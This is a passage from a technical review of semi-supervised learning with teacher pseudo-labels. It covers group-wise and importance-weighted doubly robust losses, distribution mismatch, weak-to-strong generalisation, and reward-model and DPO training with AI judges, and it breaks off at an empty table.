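The gain comes from measuring the teacher's error within each group, which removes the effect of chance in how many labels each group receives. A random sample of 100 people includes 20 from group B on average, with a standard deviation of four. Each extra person from group B, in place of one from group A, changes the teacher's measured average error by 0.05. This chance variation therefore shifts the correction by about 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the squared error when $\lambda$ is 1.

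Using a different weight for each group helps when the teacher is more informative in one group than in the other. Suppose the teacher's guesses are right on average in both groups, but in group B they are otherwise unrelated to the true labels. The number of examples and the variance of the guesses within each group stay the same, and the student estimates a separate mean for each group. The single $\lambda$ that gives the best overall estimate is 0.79.

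| Squared error | Whole population | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled-only | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| One $\lambda$ for both groups | 0.12 | 0.06 | 1.92 |
| A separate $\lambda$ for each group | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.25 |

The single $\lambda$ halves the overall error but raises group B's error by about 50%. The estimate for group B is still unbiased, but the teacher's predictions add noise to it. With separate weights, $\lambda$ is 0.99 in group A and zero in group B, so group A keeps the benefit without raising group B's error.

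Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Doubly-Robust Semi-Supervised Learning*, put this idea into a training loss. Let $L_{n,g}$ be the average loss on group $g$'s true labels, and let $L_{n,g}^f$ and $L_{N,g}^f$ be the average losses with pseudo-labels on its labelled and unlabelled inputs. Their loss is

$$\sum_g \left[\frac{n_g}{n}L_{n,g}(\theta) + \lambda_g\left(\frac{N_g}{N}L_{N,g}^f(\theta) - \frac{n_g}{n}L_{n,g}^f(\theta)\right)\right].$$

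It is unbiased for any fixed set of weights, provided that the labelled and unlabelled data come from the same population. The best weight for a group has the same form as before, but with the covariance and variance measured within the group:

$$\lambda_g^* = \frac{N_g}{n_g+N_g}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_g(\nabla\ell,\nabla h)}{\mathrm{Var}_g(\nabla h)}.$$

Here $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient computed with true labels, and $\nabla h$ is the gradient computed with pseudo-labels. The algorithm estimates the covariance and variance from the group's labelled examples and updates the weight at every training step.

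Ruah and colleagues tested this on a simulated mobile-phone network. The student had to predict the best direction for a base station to send a signal to a phone, given the phone's position. The teacher ignored buildings and always chose the direction straight to the phone. That was exactly right if nothing blocked the signal, but could be badly wrong if the phone was behind a building, where the strongest signal might arrive by reflection. The two groups were the positions with and without a clear line to the base station.

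With 150 true labels and nearly 30,000 unlabelled positions, the ordinary loss and doubly robust self-training were almost perfect at positions with a clear line of sight. Both had higher error than labelled-only training behind buildings and overall. When Ruah and colleagues tuned a single $\lambda$, it fell to zero during training, so the student gained nothing from the teacher even where the teacher was exact. With a separate weight for each group, the student matched doubly robust self-training on clear positions and labelled-only training behind buildings.

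The single weight $\lambda$ probably fell so far because it adapted to positions behind buildings, where the teacher is unreliable. On clear positions, the true labels and pseudo-labels agree, so the student soon learns them and its gradients there become small. Most of the remaining gradient then comes from the positions behind buildings.

This example is unusually favourable to separate weights, because the teacher makes no errors in one group and the groups are divided exactly where the teacher becomes weak. A map also shows which group each position belongs to, but a developer working with speech recordings may not know the speakers' accents. Grouping the recordings by the speakers' age or sex instead would help only if the teacher's errors also differed by age or sex.

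### When a small group has too few labels

Correcting each group separately does not remove the need for true labels from that group. In the original two-group example, the squared error for group B's mean cannot fall below $4/n_B$, where $n_B$ is the number of true labels from group B. Adding unlabelled examples does not lower this limit. With 20 labels, the limit is 0.2, and group B would need 80 labels to match group A.

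Tuning $\lambda$ within a small group is also risky. According to Mani and colleagues, tuning and estimating on the same $n$ labels helps only when the correlation between pseudo-labels and true labels exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.71 for a group with four labels. The correlation within each group of the original example is 0.92, so separate tuning helps with four labels but not with three. A developer with fewer than four could still correct the group's offset using a $\lambda$ chosen from the other groups or fixed in advance, but this requires at least one label from the group. If group B makes up 20 percent of the population, about one in nine random samples of ten people will include no one from it.

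Splitting a population more finely, by accent, age and sex, may isolate a teacher's weaknesses more precisely, but it leaves fewer labels in each group and so makes the corrections noisier. The developer has to decide whether the teacher's errors differ enough between groups to justify the added noise.

A developer who can choose which examples to label can put the extra labels where they are most useful. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) applies this idea to estimating averages. It divides the data into groups, or strata, corrects the teacher's predictions within each and combines the results. In simulations with two strata, where the teacher's bias or noise could differ between strata, the stratified methods improved on both labelled-only estimation and PPI++. Choosing the number of labels in each stratum helped further when the noise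 level differed between strata.

The standard rule gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the error that the teacher cannot remove. In the example where the teacher is useless for group B, the rule takes about 62 of the 100 labels from group A and 38 from group B, instead of 80 and 20. The squared error of the overall mean falls from 0.084 to 0.070. Group B's falls from 1.25 to 0.66, while group A's rises from 0.05 to 0.07.

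This rule minimises the overall error, so it does not always favour the group with the worst results. In the original example, the remaining error has the same standard deviation in both groups, so group B would still get only 20 labels. A developer who wanted equally precise estimates for the two groups would have to give each 50 labels, which would raise the overall squared error from 0.042 to about 0.057.

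## When labelled and unlabelled data contain different mixes of groups

If a developer labels 50 examples from each of groups A and B, but group B makes up only 20 percent of the population, the labelled and unlabelled data will contain different mixes of groups. Correcting each group separately handles this difference, but the plain corrected loss does not, because its proof assumes that both sets come from the same population. A mismatch can also arise by accident, and it may leave too few labels from the group on which the teacher performs worst.

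### The bias that the correction leaves behind

Let $p_U$ be group B's share of the unlabelled data and $p_L$ its share of the labelled data. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the average label in the population the unlabelled data came from, and that each group's examples have the same distribution in both sets. Let $b_A$ and $b_B$ be the teacher's mean errors in groups A and B.

With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate starts from the average pseudo-label on the unlabelled data, which contains a mean error of $(1-p_U)\,b_A + p_U\,b_B$. The correction removes the mean error on the labelled data, which is $(1-p_L)\,b_A + p_L\,b_B$. The difference is the remaining bias:

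$$(p_U - p_L)(b_B - b_A).$$

This formula does not include the teacher's overall accuracy. A teacher that is wrong in only one group causes bias, but one whose predictions are 5 too low for everyone causes none, however much the groups' shares differ.

In the two-group example, the teacher's predictions are right on average in group A and 5 too low in group B, which makes up 20 percent of the unlabelled data. If only 5 percent of the 100 labels come from group B, the remaining bias is $0.15 \times (-5) = -0.75$. Squaring the bias and adding the variance gives a squared error of about 0.62, compared with 0.25 for labelled-only training.

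| Group B's share of the labels | Remaining bias | Squared error, corrected loss | Squared error, labelled-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | 1.04 | 0.25 |
| 5% | −0.75 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 10% | −0.50 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 15% | −0.25 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 40% | +1.00 | 1.10 | 0.25 |

The corrected loss does worse than labelled-only training, which ignores the teacher, unless group B makes up between about 12 and 28 percent of the labels. Adding labels with the same mix makes the corrected loss worse relative to labelled-only training. With 1,000 labels, 5 percent of them from group B, the corrected loss still has a squared error of 0.57, while the error of labelled-only training falls to 0.025.

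Tuning $\lambda$ to minimise the variance hardly helps. The variance is lowest at $\lambda = 0.94$, where the squared error is 0.55. The squared error is lowest at $\lambda = 0.27$, where it is 0.19, but the labelled data alone are not enough to find this value, because the bias comes from the difference between the labelled and unlabelled sets.

The example favours labelled-only training because the true labels have the same mean in both groups. If group B's true labels were 5 lower on average and the teacher's mean error were the same in both groups, labelled-only training would have a bias of 0.75 and the corrected loss would have none. Which method is less biased depends on whether the groups differ more in their labels or in the teacher's errors.

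Having the student predict a separate number for each group does not fix the problem. For group B, the corrected loss weights the pseudo-labels by $p_U$ but the correction by $p_L$. If group B makes up 20 percent of the unlabelled data and 5 percent of the labelled data, the student applies only a quarter of the correction it needs, and its estimate for group B is still 3.75 too low. If group B instead makes up half of the labelled data, the student applies two and a half times the correction it needs, and its estimate is 7.5 too high.

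### Importance weights

The standard remedy is to give each labelled example an importance weight, so that the labelled data imitate the unlabelled population:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_U(x)}{p_L(x)}.$$

Here $p_U(x)$ and $p_L(x)$ measure how common inputs like $x$ are in the unlabelled and labelled data. In the example, each label from group B gets a weight of $20/5 = 4$ and each label from group A gets $80/95 \approx 0.84$. The corrected loss becomes

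$$L_w(\theta) = L_N^f(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\big[\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i) - h_\theta(x_i)\big].$$

A weighted average over the labelled data has the same expected value as a plain average over the unlabelled population. The two pseudo-label terms therefore cancel again, and the expected loss equals the risk on that population.

Zhu and colleagues propose this loss for mismatched data, but the weight they print appears to be inverted. They divide each labelled term by $\pi(x)$, which they define as the ratio of unlabelled to labelled density, so groups with too few labels would get less weight. In their proof, they replace $1/\pi$ with this same ratio, which is the correct weight. In the example, the printed definition would give group B a weight of 0.25 and leave a bias of −0.94, which is worse than using no weights.

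*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) confirms the direction. It weights each labelled point by the odds that a point like it is unlabelled. In the example above, group B has 2,000 unlabelled and five labelled people, so its odds are 400, compared with about 84 for group A. Multiplying by $n/N$ again gives 4 for group B and 0.84 for group A. A developer who does not know the groups can estimate these odds by training a classifier to tell labelled inputs from unlabelled ones.

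### What "doubly robust" means here

With a mismatch, the weights are usually estimates, so they can be wrong. Suppose the developer uses weights $v(x)$ instead of the true $w(x)$, and write $\bar\ell_\theta(x)$ for the expected loss with a true label at $x$. The bias of the loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{L}\Big[\big(v(x)-w(x)\big)\big(\bar\ell_\theta(x)-h_\theta(x)\big)\Big],$$

where the average is over the labelled population. The bias is zero if the weights are right, whatever the teacher does. It is also zero if the pseudo-labels give the right expected loss at every input, whatever the weights are. Either may be wrong, but not both.

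Because the two errors multiply, rough weights can still help a lot. If the developer believes group B makes up 15 percent of the unlabelled data when it really makes up 20, group B gets a weight of 3 and the bias shrinks from −0.75 to −0.25. If the teacher's offset in group B were also half as large, the bias would be −0.125.

The weights have to account for the characteristics that affect the teacher's errors. If a speech recogniser makes more errors on one accent, weights based on speakers' ages will do little unless age and accent are related. An accurate teacher protects against wrong weights only when $\lambda = 1$. At a lower $\lambda$, part of the loss is the ordinary labelled-only loss with the wrong weights, which the teacher's accuracy cannot correct.

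### The price of weighting

Unequal weights make an average depend more heavily on a few examples. A common measure of the cost is the effective number of labels:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

With five labels from group B and 95 from group A, the 100 labels have an effective sample size of about 68 after weighting. The weighted corrected estimate has a squared error of 0.06, a tenth of the unweighted estimate's error.

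That figure assumes exactly five labels from group B. In a random sample, the number has a standard deviation of about 2.2. If the weights stay at 4 and 0.84, each extra person from group B moves the estimate by 0.2, and this chance variation raises the squared error to 0.25, no better than labelled-only training. Recalculating the weights from the actual number of labels in each group removes most of the extra error.

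Weighting also doesn't create information about group B. With only five true labels, the squared error of its own mean is about 0.8.

Larger mismatches produce larger weights and more noise. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a compromise that raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A lower power reduces the variance but corrects less of the mismatch. In the example, taking square roots restores the effective number of labels to 94 but leaves a bias of about −0.49, so the full weights are better. The compromise is more useful when a few labels would otherwise dominate the loss.

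*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that the usual theoretical conditions for importance weighting often fail in practice, and develops a method for weights with no upper limit. Zhu and colleagues did not include mismatched data in their experiments and leave practical methods for it to future work.

### What weights cannot repair

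If group B has no labels, its weight is undefined, because it would be 20 percent divided by zero. Reweighting group A's labels cannot reveal the teacher's error in group B, so the estimate for group B is only as accurate as the teacher is there. The only way to check the teacher's accuracy in group B is to collect a few labels from that group.

Weights based on inputs also assume covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. Suppose the labelled house prices are a year old and all prices have since risen by 10 percent. The mix of houses hasn't changed, so every weight is 1. Even if the teacher predicts current prices perfectly, the corrected loss treats the rise as a teacher error and removes it.

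A change in the relation between inputs and labels is easier to handle when it comes from label shift, in which the classes' shares change but the inputs within each class do not. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) studies this case. For example, a disease may be twice as common at one clinic as at another but look the same on a scan. An ambiguous scan is then more likely to show the disease at the first clinic, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. The right weight for a labelled example is its class's share of the unlabelled data divided by that class's share of the labelled data.

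The share of each group in the unlabelled data has to be estimated, because those data have no labels. Errors in the estimates carry through to later steps. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) gives the example of a method that attaches a set of plausible labels to each prediction. When the method treats estimated weights as exact, the sets contain the true label less often than they are supposed to.

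### Estimating the class mix first

In *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation*, Pham, Herrmann and Zabih (2025) estimate the share of each class in the unlabelled data in a separate step before training the final classifier.

In the first stage, a network learns from both sets by alternately guessing the missing labels and refitting to the guesses and the true labels. When guessing, it weights each class's probability by how often that class goes unlabelled. Suppose the network gives an image a 60 percent chance of being a cat and a 40 percent chance of being a dog, and that 90 percent of cats but 50 percent of dogs lack labels. The products are 0.54 and 0.20, so if the image is unlabelled, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.54/0.74, or about 73 percent.

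The network's average prediction would be one estimate of the class shares, but it includes the network's bias. Pham, Herrmann and Zabih therefore correct it with the true labels. Let $s_c(x)$ be the predicted probability of class $c$, and $q(y)$ the estimated probability that an example of class $y$ has a label. As before, $r_i$ is 1 for a labelled example and 0 otherwise. The estimated share of class $c$ in the combined data is

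$$\hat p_c = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}\left[s_c(x_i) + \frac{r_i}{q(y_i)}\big(\mathbf{1}[y_i=c] - s_c(x_i)\big)\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_i=c]$ is 1 if the true label is $c$ and 0 otherwise. The labelled shares are known, so the unlabelled shares follow by subtraction.

This estimate is unbiased if the labelling probabilities are right. The paper also describes it as unbiased whenever the classifier is right, but this is not always true. Suppose two classes are equally common, the inputs carry no information about them, and the classifier correctly gives each class 50 percent. If half of class 1 and a tenth of class 0 have labels, but the developer assumes 30 percent for both, the formula estimates class 1's share as 83 percent instead of 50. This happens because labelling depends on the class itself, so the classifier's errors on labelled examples no longer average zero. The bias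 disappears if each input determines its class, which is nearly true of clear photographs.

In the second stage, the estimated shares stay fixed and an existing method uses them to adjust its pseudo-labels. The adjustment resembles DebiasPL's, but it uses each group's estimated share of the unlabelled data, so it need not push the pseudo-labels towards equal shares. The experiments used SimPro and BOAT as the existing methods.

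The main tests used CIFAR-10 with 500 labelled images in the largest class and about three in the smallest. The unlabelled data were either balanced or just as uneven, but with different classes being large. The table gives accuracy in percent on a balanced test set. The "corrected loss" column shows SimPro trained with a doubly robust loss that used the same estimates of the labelling probabilities.

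| Class mix of the unlabelled data | Labelled-only | FixMatch | Corrected loss | SimPro | SimPro with separate estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as labelled | 63.2 | 62.9 | 72.1 | 74.4 | 77.8 |
| Balanced | 63.3 | 67.6 | 89.8 | 93.3 | 93.7 |
| Reversed | 63.1 | 59.9 | 67.1 | 83.8 | 83.3 |
| Largest classes in the middle | 63.5 | 64.3 | 75.6 | 78.7 | 79.2 |
| Largest classes at both ends | 63.0 | 58.3 | 79.5 | 81.2 | 81.3 |

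FixMatch did worse than labelled-only training in three of the five rows. The corrected loss beat both in all five, but adjusting the pseudo-labels worked better still, by 16 points when the mix was reversed.

The small effective number of labels helps explain that gap. In the reversed data, the class with three labels has 4,000 unlabelled images, so each label represents more than a thousand images. Weighting the roughly 1,170 labels to match the unlabelled mix would reduce their effective number to fewer than 20. Pham, Herrmann and Zabih likewise attribute the poor result to instability from very small labelling probabilities. Their own method also divides by these probabilities, but only to estimate ten class shares, not to compute every training gradient.

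The separate estimate improved SimPro in nine of ten CIFAR-10 settings and BOAT in eight, mostly by about a point or less. The largest gain, 3.4 points, came when the labelled and unlabelled mixes were the same. There, SimPro's own estimate of the class shares had put about 7 percent of the images in the wrong classes, and the separate estimate cut this to under 2 percent.

On CIFAR-100, where the largest class had only 50 labels, the estimates of the class shares were poor and the final accuracy hardly changed. On STL-10, another image collection, the separate estimate raised SimPro's accuracy by 1.5 and 2.2 points in two settings. However, the alternating procedure from the first stage, which omits SimPro's confidence threshold, scored higher than either version of SimPro.

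### Weak teachers and strong students

Some researchers hope a capable enough student will overcome its teacher's errors without any correction. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that a large pre-trained model, fine-tuned on a smaller model's labels, often outperformed the smaller model. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation. The teacher learns from the labelled data and the student is fine-tuned only on the teacher's pseudo-labels, so a mismatch between the labelled and unlabelled data affects the student through the teacher.

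Whether the student can improve on its teacher depends on the kind of error. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear models trained by gradient descent. The student inherits the teacher's random error in full in directions that it learns, but suppresses most of that error in directions that it has hardly begun to learn, so a student stopped early can be better than its teacher.

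A blind spot is a feature that the teacher cannot represent but the student could have learned from true labels. The student will not learn that feature however much unlabelled data it gets. The paper's guarantee that the student will beat the teacher assumes there are no blind spots.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, reach a compatible result in a different way. They find that the student is more likely to outperform its teacher when it approximates the teacher's posterior mean, which is roughly the average prediction of all the teachers that training might have produced. This average removes errors specific to one teacher but keeps any error they share.

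Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, ask what happens when the minority group's share differs between the teacher's and the student's data. A spurious correlation is a pattern that usually predicts the label but doesn't determine it. In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The minority group is the waterbirds in front of land and the landbirds in front of water.

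The theory also uses linear models. The label depends only on core features, such as a bird's shape, but the teacher's representation mixes these with group features, such as the background. The minority share is $p_L$ in the labelled data used to train the teacher, $p_U$ in the pseudo-labelled data used to train the student, and $t$ in the test data.

The result is simplest when unlabelled data are plentiful and the student represents the groups in a way unrelated to the teacher's. Apart from a common factor for label noise and the number of labels, the models' errors are then

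$$\text{teacher: } k + D\,(t-p_L)^2, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + D\,(p_U-p_L)^2.$$

Here $k$ is one plus the number of group features the teacher uses, and $D$ measures how far apart the two groups are on those features.

The squared difference arises for the same reason that a regression line is least certain far from the middle of its data. The teacher's fit is most reliable at the group mix it trained on. This student cannot reproduce the teacher's group-specific errors, so it averages them over its own data. The errors largely cancel if the two mixes match, but otherwise the average depends on the teacher's fit at a different mix, where the uncertainty grows with the square of the distance between the two.

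With $k = 2$, $D = 10$ and a balanced test set, the formulas give these errors.

| Minority share, teacher's data | Minority share, student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 50% | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Balancing the student's data makes the student worse if the teacher's data were unbalanced. If a teacher trained on balanced data labels unbalanced data, the student can be worse than the teacher. The best proportion of a group in the unlabelled data, $p_U$, can differ from its proportion in the labelled data, $p_L$, if the teacher and student represent the groups in similar ways.

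This theory makes more favourable assumptions about the teacher than the two-group example does. With unlimited labels, the teacher would be exactly right in both groups, so all its error comes from having a limited sample. A lasting bias, such as an offset of 5 in group B, would add to the errors in the table.

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction with five pre-trained image models, which formed ten teacher–student pairs. They trained only the final classifier of each model. Besides Waterbirds, they used BFFHQ, a set of faces in which age and gender are correlated, and ImageNet-9, in which objects appear on backgrounds typical of their class. They built a fourth set, BG-COCO, from images of cats indoors and dogs outdoors.

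They kept each teacher fixed and raised the share of minority examples in the student's data without changing the total number of examples. Any change in the student's lead over the teacher therefore came from the student. The table shows how many of the ten pairs had average accuracy that moved as the theory predicts.

| Dataset | Minority share in the original data | Balanced teacher: student improved | Unbalanced teacher: student got worse |
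|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 10 | 7 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 10 | 8 |
| ImageNet-9 | 0% | 7 | 9 |
| BG-COCO | 5% | 9 | 8 |

Accuracy on the worst group followed the same pattern in most pairs. The ten pairs share five models, so they are not ten independent tests. The result for unbalanced teachers still suggests that collecting more unlabelled examples of a neglected group may harm the student if the teacher has not learned to label that group.

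### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no group labels. After the usual training, they select the unlabelled examples on which the student is most confident and retrain it on their pseudo-labels. They also replace cross-entropy with a loss that limits the penalty for disagreeing with a pseudo-label:

$$\frac{1-s^q}{q},$$

where $s$ is the probability that the student gives to the pseudo-label. With $q = 0.7$, this loss never exceeds about 1.4.

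Retraining raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean improvement, as a percentage of the original accuracy, was 7.0 percent on Waterbirds, 4.3 percent on BFFHQ and 11.7 percent on ImageNet-9. Worst-group accuracy rose by 21 percent on Waterbirds and 4 percent on BFFHQ. ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group.

Selecting confident examples accounted for most of the improvement when the teacher's data were unbalanced and the student's were balanced. On Waterbirds, retraining on all the examples instead of only the confident ones lowered average accuracy by 4.8 points and worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points. Switching the loss back to cross-entropy lowered them by only 1.0 and 2.4 points.

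In the model pairs that Liu and colleagues examined in this setting, the confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all had correct pseudo-labels. The remedy therefore improves results for the minority group by discarding most of that group's examples, which brings the mix of groups in the student's training data closer to the teacher's. This makes sense if the pre-trained student already has features that work for both groups and mainly needs to avoid training on wrong labels. The remedy would not help the student learn anything about the minority group that can only be learned from minority examples.

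The settings also came from a search over several values of $q$ and of the fraction to keep. The data splits allow for a validation set with equal numbers of examples from each group. A developer who has such a set could also use its true labels to measure the teacher's error in each group directly.

### Can a strong student outgrow a biased teacher?

The results for larger shifts are less encouraging. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) compared a student trained on a teacher's pseudo-labels with the teacher and with the same student trained on true labels. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the teacher scored 54.9 percent, the student trained on pseudo-labels 66.8 percent and the student trained on true labels 74.5 percent. The pseudo-labels therefore closed about 61 percent of the gap between the teacher and the student trained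 on true labels.

The student then trained on data unlike the teacher's: wildlife photographs from new cameras, tissue samples from another hospital and satellite images from other years. The pseudo-labels closed only 1.8 percent of the gap on average. On artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, the student did worse than its teacher for 11 of 19 types of corruption. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that confident wrong labels do more damage under such shifts, and that students trained on pseudo-labels usually do worse than those trained on true labels even without a shift.

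A more flexible student can do worse because it reproduces the teacher's group-wide error more closely. It will outperform its teacher on that group only if something else, such as its pre-training, moves its predictions away from the teacher's.

Using several teachers helps if they make different mistakes. Jeon and colleagues trained teachers from different random starting points and let the student learn how much weight to give each one. The student first trained on examples where all the teachers agreed, which gave it a reasonable basis for choosing between them. With three teachers, this closed 16 percent of the gap on the shifted data, and the student usually gave the best teacher the most weight, although it had no true labels. But if all the teachers mislabel the same group in the same way, the student starts by learning those wrong labels.

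## Whether correcting the loss improves results in practice

A developer who uses the corrected loss has to run the teacher on the labelled data as well and deal with the instability described earlier. The extra work is worthwhile only if the student outperforms both a model trained only on labelled data and one trained with the ordinary loss. The corrected loss does better in most experiments since 2023, but many of the gains are small and several of the comparisons have flaws.

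### The first tests

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues tested doubly robust self-training on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 120,000 training images. They kept between 1 and 100 percent of the labels and trained the teacher on the labeled images. With the DaViT-T network, the corrected loss beat the ordinary loss by 5.5 points when 20 percent of the images had labels, and by 5.3 points when 80 percent did. These results relied on the gradual schedule described earlier.

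The students had trained for only 20 passes through the data, which was far too few. The table shows accuracy, in percent, after longer training with 10 percent of the labels.

| Passes | Labelled-only | Pseudo-labels only | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.0 | 17.0 | 19.4 | 21.9 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 30.4 | 36.7 |
| 100 | 35.6 | 44.4 | 42.4 | 46.0 |

The corrected loss led the next best method by 6.3 points after 50 training passes but by only 1.6 after 100, so some of its advantage came from learning faster. It still beat the ordinary loss in another test, where a teacher trained for 300 passes reached up to 88 percent accuracy.

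On a smaller version of the dataset, with 100 images per class, the corrected loss beat the ordinary loss at five of seven label fractions, but never by more than 0.7 percentage points. The test set had 5,000 images, so an accuracy of 25 percent has a standard error of about 0.6 points. These differences could easily be due to chance.

When every label is present, the ordinary loss has the same formula as labelled-only training, yet the two scored 34.3 and 31.1 percent. Something else about the training must have differed. For example, the student may also have trained on pseudo-labels for the labelled images. Gaps of about three points in this experiment are therefore weak evidence that unlabelled data helped.

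Zhu and colleagues also trained detectors to find cars, pedestrians and other objects from laser scans alone, using nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes. The table gives mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

| Share of labels used | Labelled-only | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
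| 1/24 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| 1/16 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 12.3 |
| 1/4 | 25.7 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

Correcting the loss helped when labels were scarce and the teacher was poor. With a quarter of the labels, the teacher was better and the ordinary loss outperformed the corrected one. The method of Arazo and colleagues improves the pseudo-labels instead. Even with 1/16 of the labels, it scored almost as well as the corrected loss (12.2) and did better on a second, composite measure.

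The corrected loss was also sensitive to the confidence threshold for pseudo-labels. With 1/16 of the labels, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 cut its score from 12.3 to 8.1, well below that of labelled-only training. The score with the ordinary loss fell only to 11.1. This may be because a stricter threshold leaves fewer pseudo-labelled objects in the labelled scenes, which makes the subtracted term noisier.

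### Similar accuracy, better probabilities

Experiments by Schmutz and colleagues suggest that the correction improves a model's probabilities more than its accuracy. They trained a small network on 1,000 labelled handwritten digits from MNIST. The ordinary and corrected losses gave almost the same accuracy at every λ, but the corrected model was better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often its predictions were right.

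On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the corrected and ordinary losses again gave the same accuracy for small λ. At values near 10, far above the 0 to 1 that most other methods use, the corrected loss often gave significantly better accuracy too. It also gave a lower cross-entropy than training on the labelled data alone, which the ordinary loss never did. This fits the earlier observation that the subtracted term discourages overconfidence.

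The corrected version's gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10 disappeared when it was compared with the original FixMatch. On CIFAR-100, it was less accurate than the original (71.2 percent against 71.9) but had a lower cross-entropy (1.42 against 1.51). Correcting three older methods that reward consistent predictions for altered inputs made little difference to accuracy or cross-entropy.

### Language models with few human preferences

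By 2026, researchers were applying the correction to language models, with an AI judge as the teacher. Frankel and colleagues tested their method on three kinds of training and called these versions ABC-Align.

A reward model learns to score answers from pairs in which one answer is marked as better. If $m$ is the score of the better answer minus the score of the other, the loss is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-m}\big),$$

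so training widens the gap between the two scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same loss to adjust the language model itself, making the better answer more likely relative to a frozen copy of the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works like the reward training for speech recognition described earlier, with several answers to a question in place of several transcripts of a recording.

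The AI judge chooses between two answers, or scores one, when there is no true label. If it chooses the wrong answer, $m$ changes sign and training pushes the scores in the wrong direction.

Frankel and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the reward model and trained only the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation into a score. They took about 80,000 pairs from the Skywork collection and kept 2,000 for testing. They gave the student true labels for 1, 5 or 10 percent of the rest (roughly 800, 3,900 or 7,800 pairs). To imitate a teacher's labels for the remaining pairs, they randomly flipped 5, 10 or 20 percent of the true labels.

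ABC-Align was the most accurate method in all nine combinations, usually 3 to 7 points ahead of PP-SSL and the ordinary loss. In the hardest case, with 1 percent of the labels available and 20 percent of the pseudo-labels flipped, it scored 77 percent, compared with 70 percent for PP-SSL and 64 percent for labelled-only training. The ordinary loss was competitive with PP-SSL when 5 percent of the pseudo-labels were wrong but fell behind it at 20 percent.

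Random flips are a weak test of whether a loss corrects teacher bias, because they average out. They also make the ordinary loss's poor results hard to explain. Even if each noisy pseudo-label were worth only a tenth of a true label, 77,000 of them would be worth as much as the largest labelled set in the experiment, and a student with one trainable layer should have been able to learn from them.

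A second experiment used real teachers, which were smaller reward models, to label the pairs. Their labels differed from people's mostly over style, such as length and formatting. The table gives accuracy, in percent, with 5 percent of the true labels.

| Teacher | Agreement with people | Labelled-only | Ordinary loss | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82 | 66 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
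| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74 | 66 | 68 | 71 | 78 |
| GPT-2-large | 66 | 66 | 64 | 70 | 73 |
| Random scoring layer | 50 | 66 | 55 | 66 | 71 |

As the theory predicts, PP-SSL improved on labelled-only training with the three informative teachers and matched it when the teacher was useless. With the two weakest teachers, the ordinary loss did worse than labelled-only training.

ABC-Align's result with the useless teacher is suspicious. A teacher that agrees with people half the time gives practically no information about their preferences, so the best weights should make the method equivalent to labelled-only training. Yet ABC-Align scored five points higher than labelled-only training. The pseudo-labels may have acted as a penalty on extreme scores, or the method may have suited the chosen step size better. Either effect could also explain ABC-Align's leads of three to seven points in the other rows.

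Frankel and colleagues also compared the adaptive weights with fixed ones, using 5 percent of the labels and 10 percent flips. ABC-Align scored about 68 percent with adaptive weights and 69 with the best fixed pair, while PP-SSL scored about 64 and 67. ABC-Align's lead was about four points with adaptive weights but only two with the best fixed ones, so about half of the four-point lead came from PP-SSL's poor choice of λ. These scores are hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which ABC-Align reached 77 percent with a fifth as many labels and twice as many flips.

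The advantage also held on other preference datasets. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, ABC-Align scored 69.2 percent, PP-SSL 67.0, the ordinary loss 64.8 and training on labelled data alone 61.1. The four methods ranked in the same order on a second benchmark, PPE, including on its mathematics questions.

### DPO and GRPO

For DPO, Frankel and colleagues trained every parameter of Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs, again with 10 percent of the pseudo-labels flipped. The table shows the percentage of 2,000 held-out pairs in which the trained model favoured the better answer.

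| Share of true labels | Labelled-only | Ordinary loss | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
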